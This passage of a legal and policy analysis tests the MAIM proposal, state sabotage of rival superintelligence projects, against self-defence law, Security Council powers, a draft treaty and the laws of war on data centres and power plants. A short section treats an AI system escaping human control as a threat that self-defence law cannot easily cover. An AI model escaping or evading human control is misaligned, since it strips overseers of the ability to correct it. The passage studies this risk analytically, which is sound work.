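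Hendrycks and Khoja propose a way to find out what a rival intends. If the rival hardens its project against sabotage and refuses transparency and negotiation, even after milder interventions, they argue that other states will have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions". But a state whose data centres have just been sabotaged has an innocent reason to protect them. Mazarr recommends that the United States hide, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure, because a rival that expects a first strike to fail has less reason to try one. Hendrycks and Khoja would count that hardening as evidence of belligerence.

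If intelligence showed that a government planned to use its new AI system to disable a rival's nuclear forces as soon as the system was ready, the rival would have a serious argument that it was in its last window of opportunity to defend itself. But that argument would depend on the plan, and a state can race towards superintelligence without planning such an attack.

### Loss of control and covert action

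The other half of MAIM's argument is that a superintelligence might escape human control. That danger could be as great as any in the nuclear cases, but nobody intends it. The right of self-defence applies to attacks, not accidents. A country whose neighbour runs an unsafe reactor or a careless virus laboratory has legal claims against that neighbour, but Article 51 does not let it bomb the facility.

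The legal position might change once an uncontrolled system began causing destruction abroad. Some states claim a right to use force against armed groups in a country whose government is unwilling or unable to stop them, and a lawyer could try to extend that disputed doctrine to a rogue AI. But the doctrine still requires an actual or imminent armed attack, and MAIM calls for sabotage before the system exists. Loss of control is the danger that is hardest to fit within self-defence, even though it threatens every country.

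Article 51 also requires a state to report measures of self-defence to the Security Council immediately. Israel wrote to the Council about its 2025 operation, and the United States did so on 27 June. A state that secretly sabotages a training run cannot report its actions without giving up its secrecy. Hendrycks and Khoja consider anonymity acceptable because the risk of sabotage can deter a state whether or not it can identify the saboteur.

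Failing to report to the Security Council does not make lawful self-defence unlawful. In the *Nicaragua* case, however, the International Court of Justice treated the lack of a report as one sign of whether a state itself believed it was acting in self-defence. The duty to report does not apply to sabotage below the threshold of force, but it is a problem for covert operations that cause physical damage, as Stuxnet did.

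### Whether automated AI research changes the answer

In early 2024, Corn and Jensen wrote for the Lieber Institute that China's AI development was extremely unlikely to be an imminent armed attack. They were thinking mainly of China's advantage in data and its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and were not addressing intelligence recursion.

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. People still supervised the work, so it was not recursion, which would be fully autonomous. But such a steep rise in six months makes recursion harder to dismiss as speculation and shortens the time in which a rival could react.

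Under Schmitt's test, this figure strengthens the claim that the window for self-defence is closing and, on his relaxed version, the claim about capability. It is not evidence that anyone has decided to attack, so Corn and Jensen's conclusion still holds, though a government could now dispute it more credibly than in 2024. Because the figure comes from an American company, China's government would be the first able to use it to argue for self-defence.

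### If China made the same claim

Americans have begun to discuss such strikes in public. In *Superpowers and AGI*, the CNAS report of August 2026, Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, considers the possibility that China reaches AGI first. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes him suggesting that a state in second place could sabotage the leader's systems, and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He also lists strikes on data centres as an option, possibly before China has AGI. Stokes calls strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to the French-language report *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*. He asks the government to plan for strikes, but stops well short of recommending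 them.

A news search found no official Chinese response. The nearest statement is reported in Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China, says FM* (2026). On 9 September, the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning answered American accusations that Chinese firms had copied US models, and called for cooperation on AI. 华侨网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), a Chinese-language commentary on Stokes's proposal, calls such threats a serious breach of the basic norms of international relations, but concedes that a think tank's report is not American policy. It also relays an objection to what lawyers would call preventive self-defence, from the American arms analyst William Hartung, who warns that striking data centres over what China might or might not do with them later would be extremely reckless.

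Suppose an American laboratory is approaching recursion. China cannot trust American assurances, may soon be unable to catch up, and could lose its nuclear deterrent if the system works. Every step in Hendrycks and Khoja's argument would then support a Chinese strike on the laboratory. This is consistent as strategy, and they could accept it, since MAIM is mutual by design and they use Russia's distrust of American promises as an example.

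Few American officials would accept the legal consequence of this argument. If China's strike were lawful, the United States could not lawfully respond with force, because a state has no right of self-defence against lawful self-defence. If one superintelligence threatens every country, every country could claim the same right as China and ask its allies to join in collective self-defence. Each government would judge for itself how advanced the project was, probably from poor intelligence. Opinio Juris predicts that the last-window test would produce honest mistakes at best and, more often, pretexts for aggression. A government that wants to rely on the test against China should expect China to invoke it too.

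### Permission from the Security Council or by treaty

The Security Council can authorise force without finding that an armed attack has occurred. Under Article 39 of the Charter, a "threat to the peace" is enough, and the Council has wide discretion over what counts as one. It could treat an unsafe superintelligence project as a threat even if the danger was accidental, and so authorise force where self-defence does not permit it. However, a permanent member could veto force against its own project, because a party to a dispute must abstain from Council votes on peaceful settlement but not from votes on force.

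A treaty could avoid the Security Council veto among the states that joined it. The companion website to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, contains a draft treaty against superintelligence. Its Article XII would permit "Protective Actions", from cyber sabotage and the seizure of chips to military strikes on AI hardware. A party would need credible evidence that someone was pursuing superintelligence, or was about to, in breach of the treaty's prohibitions. Outside emergencies, it would first have to try other measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. As soon as security allowed, it would have to publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping. An executive council would review the action afterwards.

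These terms fix several of MAIM's weaknesses. They give states a shared standard of evidence and require publicity where MAIM allows secrecy. The parties also agree in advance not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression or retaliate against it. The African Union's founding treaty offers some precedent for such consent, since it lets the Union intervene in a member state to stop genocide and other grave crimes. The doubts about advance consent remain, because the Charter prevails over conflicting treaties and no treaty may override the core of the ban on force.

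Article XII also covers states that never join, and the parties cannot rely on consent to justify striking them. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without that state's agreement. If the parties bombed an outside state's data centre, that state could regard the strike as an armed attack and defend itself.

Article XII of the treaty invokes Article 51 of the UN Charter and declares that self-defence may require pre-emptive action against superintelligence, apparently to address this problem. But a group of states cannot turn an outsider's research into an armed attack by agreeing that it is one. If nearly all states joined the treaty and acted on it for years, they might eventually change customary law. Until then, a strike on a non-party would need the Security Council's approval or a real case of self-defence. The Council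 might be easier to persuade if the United States and China were both parties, since neither would have much reason to protect a third country's project, but Russia, France or the United Kingdom could still veto the strike.

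## Civilian data centres, power plants and the norms that protect them

The objection's fourth premise is that the norms protecting civilian infrastructure will weaken if states start treating maiming attacks as normal. Some of these norms are much stronger than others. The main peacetime norm written specifically for infrastructure is a voluntary commitment about cyber operations, but binding law governs every attack in war.

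### A voluntary norm for peacetime

In 2015 a UN Group of Governmental Experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on norms for state behaviour in cyberspace. Under paragraph 13(f) of their report, a state should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity contrary to its obligations under international law that intentionally damages critical infrastructure or impairs its service to the public. The General Assembly endorsed the report later that year. A later group repeated the norm in 2021 and gave health care, energy, finance and telecommunications as examples of critical sectors, but left each state to decide which of its infrastructure is critical.

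A state does not break the law merely by ignoring a voluntary norm. Paragraph 13(f) also refers to existing obligations, so on a literal reading it discourages only what some other rule already forbids. A saboteur who agreed with Corn and Jensen that corrupting training data need not break any rule could therefore claim to respect the norm as well. The norm also does not clearly protect a data centre that only trains models, since such a centre may not yet serve the public.

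Premise 4 is more persuasive for power plants, which do serve the public. A voluntary norm lasts only while states expect one another to follow it, and governments maintain that expectation largely by complaining about breaches. In 2024, American agencies accused Chinese state hackers of maintaining access to American energy, water and transport networks so they could disrupt those networks in a crisis. China denies this. If the United States announced that it had prepared cyberattacks on the power supply of Chinese data centres, as Hendrycks advises, it would find that complaint much harder to make.

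### When the law of war begins

The law of armed conflict would apply immediately to a missile strike on a foreign data centre, even if the attacker wanted no war. Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt explain in Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* that an international armed conflict begins when one state engages in hostilities with another, even if neither declares it. The victim may then also treat the attacker's military assets, including any data centres its armed forces use, as potential targets.

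The threshold is less clear for cyberattacks. Malware that destroys equipment could have the same result as a missile, but CCDCOE's *Military objectives* reports disagreement over whether manipulating data alone counts as an "attack" under the targeting rules.

Those rules divide all objects into civilian objects, which nobody may attack, and military objectives. An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Even then, the rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the attacker should expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The attacker must also take feasible precautions, such as verifying the target and choosing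 a less harmful method where one would work.

### A data centre with many users

Suppose a company is training a frontier model in a building that also hosts patient records for hospitals, payment systems for banks and logistics software for the army.

The army's software is the easiest ground for classifying the building as a military objective. In Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* (2026), Schmitt writes that the amount of civilian use makes no difference to this classification. On the majority view, the whole building becomes a military objective, though Schmitt thinks the rest stays civilian if the attacker can identify the military part and hit it alone. Each building needs its own assessment, so if the company moved the army's software across the road, an attacker could strike the new building but would need another reason to strike the one with the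 training run. This makes MAIM harder to justify legally, because its purpose is to stop the training run.

An attacker who wants to target the training run itself must rely on its "purpose", which in this area of law means intended future use. Schmitt warns that this ground is easy to abuse, because almost anything might one day serve an army. The attacker needs evidence reliable enough for a reasonable commander to conclude that the enemy will use the object militarily, not just that it could. A model that the army had arranged to run in the same building as soon as training finished could meet this test, but a general-purpose model that a company plans to sell to the public would not, even if generals might later want it.

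The advantage must also be definite. The US Defense Department's manual, which Schmitt quotes, requires it to be "concrete and perceptible" and not speculative, although it need not be immediate. MAIM's defenders fear a chain of events in which the training succeeds, further automated research produces a superintelligence, the superintelligence designs a new weapon, and the state builds and uses it. Each step may be plausible, but an advantage that depends on all of them is hard to call definite. The enormous stakes do not solve this problem, because the attacker must be able to foresee a military benefit firmly enough before its size is considered.

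Timing is also a problem for MAIM. Klonowska and Schmitt write that a data centre is a target only if it is in military use now or such use is planned, so past training of a military AI system there is not enough. A state following MAIM would want to strike before the model is dangerous, when evidence of military use is likely to be weakest. If it waits until the army has the model, the data centre where it was trained may no longer matter.

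Schmitt is clear that political pressure on an enemy is not a military advantage, so sabotage meant mainly as a signal, which Hendrycks and Khoja also want, would fail the test. The United States defines targets more broadly than most states do, including objects that sustain an enemy's ability to wage war, such as oil exports that pay for it. A government might stretch that definition to cover an AI industry that supports a whole economy, but most states and commentators reject the US view.

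If the building qualifies, the attacker still has to consider the effects on the hospitals and banks. According to Klonowska and Schmitt, the United States and Israel treat the whole of such a building as military, so they do not count the loss of its civilian servers as civilian harm. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) does count it. Under both approaches, foreseeable deaths and injuries elsewhere count, so an attacker would have to consider patients who lose critical care because a hospital's systems fail. Customers' loss of access to a banking app would not normally count unless it led to something like severe hunger.

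Backups reduce an attack's military advantage, which is weighed against civilian harm. If the company keeps copies of its partly trained model elsewhere, a strike destroys expensive chips but not the training progress. The duty to take precautions favours the lower rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder, because an attacker who could stop the military work with a precise cyber operation would generally have to use that instead of a missile.

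All these judgements require knowledge that an attacker may lack. Buzatu (2026), in *Bombing Clouds*, points out that cloud providers move work between sites and hide what each site is doing, for good security reasons. On the prevailing view, an attacker who remains in doubt must treat the site as civilian.

### Power plants as targets

The example escalation ladder from Hendrycks and colleagues lists both data centres and "corresponding power plants" as targets for cyberattacks and kinetic attacks. Attacking either target stops the computers, so the two are strategically interchangeable, but the attacker must justify each one separately under international law.

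A power station is normally a civilian object, and it remains one when it supplies a civilian data centre, however dangerous the AI model there may seem. If the data centre supports military operations, the power station may become a military objective, even when almost all its electricity goes to homes. An attack on it must then also be proportionate, which is a far harder test to meet for a city's power station than for a generator that serves only the data centre.

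The International Criminal Court has applied this test to recent attacks on infrastructure. In 2024 it issued warrants for Sergei Shoigu, Russia's former defence minister, and Valery Gerasimov, its chief military officer, over strikes on Ukraine's electricity network. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that the strikes were aimed at civilian objects, according to the news station WTOP. They added that even where an installation might have been a military objective, the expected civilian harm was clearly excessive. A commander planning to cut a city's power to stop a training run would have reason to take these warrants seriously, though they are not convictions.

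Nuclear power stations have special protection under Article 56 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. States may not attack a station, even if it is a military objective, when the attack could release radiation and cause severe civilian losses. The protection ends only if the station's electricity regularly, significantly and directly supports military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to stop that support. Article 56 also protects military objectives near the station if attacking them could cause such a release. This matters for AI because technology companies have begun to put data centres beside reactors. In 2024, Amazon bought a data-centre site next to the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania.

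China has joined the protocol, but the United States has not. The protocol binds its parties in a conflict with an outsider only if the outsider accepts and applies it, so Article 56 would probably not govern a war between the two. Customary law would apply instead, and it requires "particular care" in attacking nuclear power stations to avoid releasing radiation. The ordinary rules on civilian objects and proportionality would still apply, and an attack that risked a meltdown to delay an AI project would be very hard to defend under them. The difference between the protocol and customary law matters more for limited attacks, such as cutting a reactor's connection to the grid, where the attacker could argue that a release was unlikely.

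### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began their war against Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. The attacks caused fires and power failures, and the firefighting did further damage. A third Amazon centre, in Bahrain, was damaged soon afterwards, possibly by a drone that landed nearby. Banking and food-delivery apps failed across the region, and Buzatu also lists payment, transport and logistics services among those affected. The centres in the Emirates were still not working normally eleven days later. In September, Amazon said it had been unable to restore access to the data and other resources at two of the three sites, according to ABC News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026).

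Iranian state television said that Iran had attacked the centres to identify their role in supporting enemy military and intelligence activities. Klonowska and Schmitt answer that an attacker must establish a target's military role before attacking it. They found no public evidence that the centres were doing military work and thought it unlikely that the American armed forces would use them for their most sensitive operations. They concluded that the strikes were unlawful unless the centres were in military use or were almost certain to be put to such use later. Opinio Juris calls the strikes likely war crimes and argues that a missile or drone cannot separate military data from civilian data on shared servers, so even an attack on a centre with real military use risks being indiscriminate.

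*Clouds of war* (2026), an assessment by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, warns that because cloud computing crosses borders, an army's data may be stored in a neutral country, and an enemy that wants to cut off access to it may spread the war there. UNIDIR also notes that companies build data centres to withstand hackers and natural disasters, not military attack.

The Gulf strikes are not a case of MAIM. Iran was already fighting a war and gave a military reason for attacking. It did not demand that anyone stop developing AI, and there is no public evidence that the three centres were training a frontier model.

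A later campaign looks more like MAIM in its effects. In September 2026 Russia struck data centres in Kyiv. Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) reports that one of them had to shut down, which interrupted several television channels. In October Ukraine hit Russian data centres, including one at Sasovo that houses two of the technology company Yandex's three supercomputers. Mikhail Klimarev, a Russian internet activist, told reporters that this "effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race". But the two countries had been at full-scale war for more than four years, and ABC News describes the attacks as part of their campaigns against each other's infrastructure. It does not suggest that Ukraine acted out of fear of Russian AI.

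These events complicate premise 4. Commercial data centres went from an unprecedented target to a familiar one in about seven months, and MAIM played no part in that, so its defenders can fairly say that the norm was already eroding. But the attackers at least claimed to be following the wartime rules. Xinhua's *Russia raids Ukrainian data centers* (2026) quotes Russia's defence ministry as saying that its strikes would disrupt military logistics and the control of troops. In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice reasoned that a state which defends its conduct by appealing to an exception confirms the rule, whether or not the exception applies. A government that openly bombed a data centre in peacetime because of the model inside would be claiming an exception that does not exist. Each such attack could therefore damage the norm more than another wartime strike under a doubtful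 military pretext.

### Safeguards for civilians

Hendrycks and colleagues propose three ways to limit the harm. The first is to build large AI data centres far from cities, as the nuclear powers did with missile silos. The second is for states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site is creating dangerous models and reveal no trade secrets. The third is to use what the inspections find to spare data centres that only run consumer services.

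International law also requires states to take feasible precautions to protect their own civilians from the effects of attacks, which lawyers call passive precautions. In *Data Centers at War*, Klonowska and Schmitt (2026) stress that peacetime decisions about where to put data centres and how to protect them may determine the danger to civilians once war begins. The ICRC's *Before the fighting begins* (2026) likewise urges states to plan military objectives with civilian protection in mind.

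In their March article, Klonowska and Schmitt describe how an army could limit its use of civilian data centres. It could keep its work out of them entirely, as South Korea does with its own defence data centre, or put only its classified data in physically separate facilities. If it has to share, it could at least avoid centres that hold critical data for hospitals and banks.

This advice overlaps with that of Hendrycks and colleagues on siting, but separation would also protect civilians from losing essential services, which distance does not. If a data centre in a desert holds a city's hospital records, its location keeps residents away from an explosion, but their hospitals would still lose those records if the data centre were destroyed. To make MAIM safer, states would need to keep frontier training apart from essential services as well as away from cities. Companies have a commercial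 reason not to separate training from services, because they can use the same chips to train models and to serve customers.

Protecting civilians may also require backups, stronger buildings and air defence, but Hendrycks and Khoja discourage heavy hardening of AI projects. By separating civilian servers from AI training clusters, a state could fortify the servers that hospitals need and leave the clusters exposed. Few governments are likely to accept such exposure without a reliable agreement that rivals would do the same. If a government fails to separate its data centres, the attacker must still obey the rules on proportionality and precautions.

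### Whether the norms will adapt

Hendrycks and Khoja reply to this kind of objection that "norms will adapt to strategic realities", and observe that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They expect that as officials come to understand superintelligence, building it will look more threatening and sabotaging it will look more acceptable. Governments will then, in their view, have little difficulty justifying sabotage to their own citizens and to other states.

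States could plausibly come to tolerate MAIM attacks, as the muted reaction to Stuxnet suggests, but their tolerance would not make the attacks lawful. States came to tolerate nuclear deterrence without amending the ban on force, and they could tolerate MAIM while still regarding the attacks as illegal.

Changing the ban itself would be much harder. Under Article 108 of the Charter, an amendment needs the votes of two-thirds of the General Assembly and then ratification by at least 129 of the UN's 193 members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. The few amendments so far have enlarged two UN councils and changed the related voting rules.

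States can also change how they interpret a treaty through consistent practice that shows their agreement. The Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members for important Security Council decisions, but in 1971 the International Court of Justice accepted that a permanent member's abstention does not block a decision, because the Council had long acted on that basis and UN members had generally accepted it. A right to sabotage AI projects would need similar acceptance, which is hard to establish through secret attacks. The ban on aggressive force is also widely regarded as a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that only another rule of the same rank can modify it. The international community as a whole would have to accept the new rule, which would take far more than an understanding between the United States and China.

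Hendrycks and Khoja could argue separately that the law should change, because a rule that protects a reckless project endangers everyone. This is their best answer to the objection, but they would need to say who decides which projects are reckless. If each state decides for itself, a government could also use the new rule to justify bombing a rival's biology laboratories or chip factories by describing them as a threat to its survival. A narrower rule, with agreed evidence and outside review, would avoid much of this danger, but it would resemble an arms-control treaty more than the unilateral threats with which MAIM begins.

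### Restraint and resilience instead of threats

Mazarr proposes almost the reverse of MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress and cooperate against dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Each would watch the other's programme closely and keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. Above all, each would make its society more resilient by protecting critical infrastructure, improving cybersecurity and preparing to keep essential services running after an attack. Mazarr argues that nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to win by striking first, and that MAIM wrongly makes the first strike central.

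This plan is easy to defend legally. The promise not to attack largely repeats what the Charter already requires, and much of the work on resilience would help states meet their duty to protect civilians. Its weakness is enforcement. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary halt to AI development because armies want the capabilities that would trigger it, and they predict that states will break treaties without "the threat of force". Hendrycks and Khoja add that wary rivals would not agree to a halt unless they could detect and stop violations.

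This reply only partly answers Mazarr, who asks for restraint in attacking but not for a halt to building AI. A state that kept investing would not have to trust its rival to pause. But the plan depends on AI advancing gradually enough for both sides to keep up, and Mazarr accepts that the calm could end if states saw a single decisive threshold approaching. The plan also lets the race continue, so it offers less protection if the greatest danger is that one of the competitors loses control of its AI.

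States can also enforce an agreement without force, through inspections, sanctions, export controls and the threat to resume whatever they had agreed to stop. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles relied on inspections and a right to withdraw, and the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under it. The treaty collapsed in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of cheating and withdrew. The United States could respond by building its own missiles. But if a state broke an AI agreement to gain a lead that nobody could close, withdrawal might come too late, which is why MAIM's defenders want to be able to disable a project as well as detect it.
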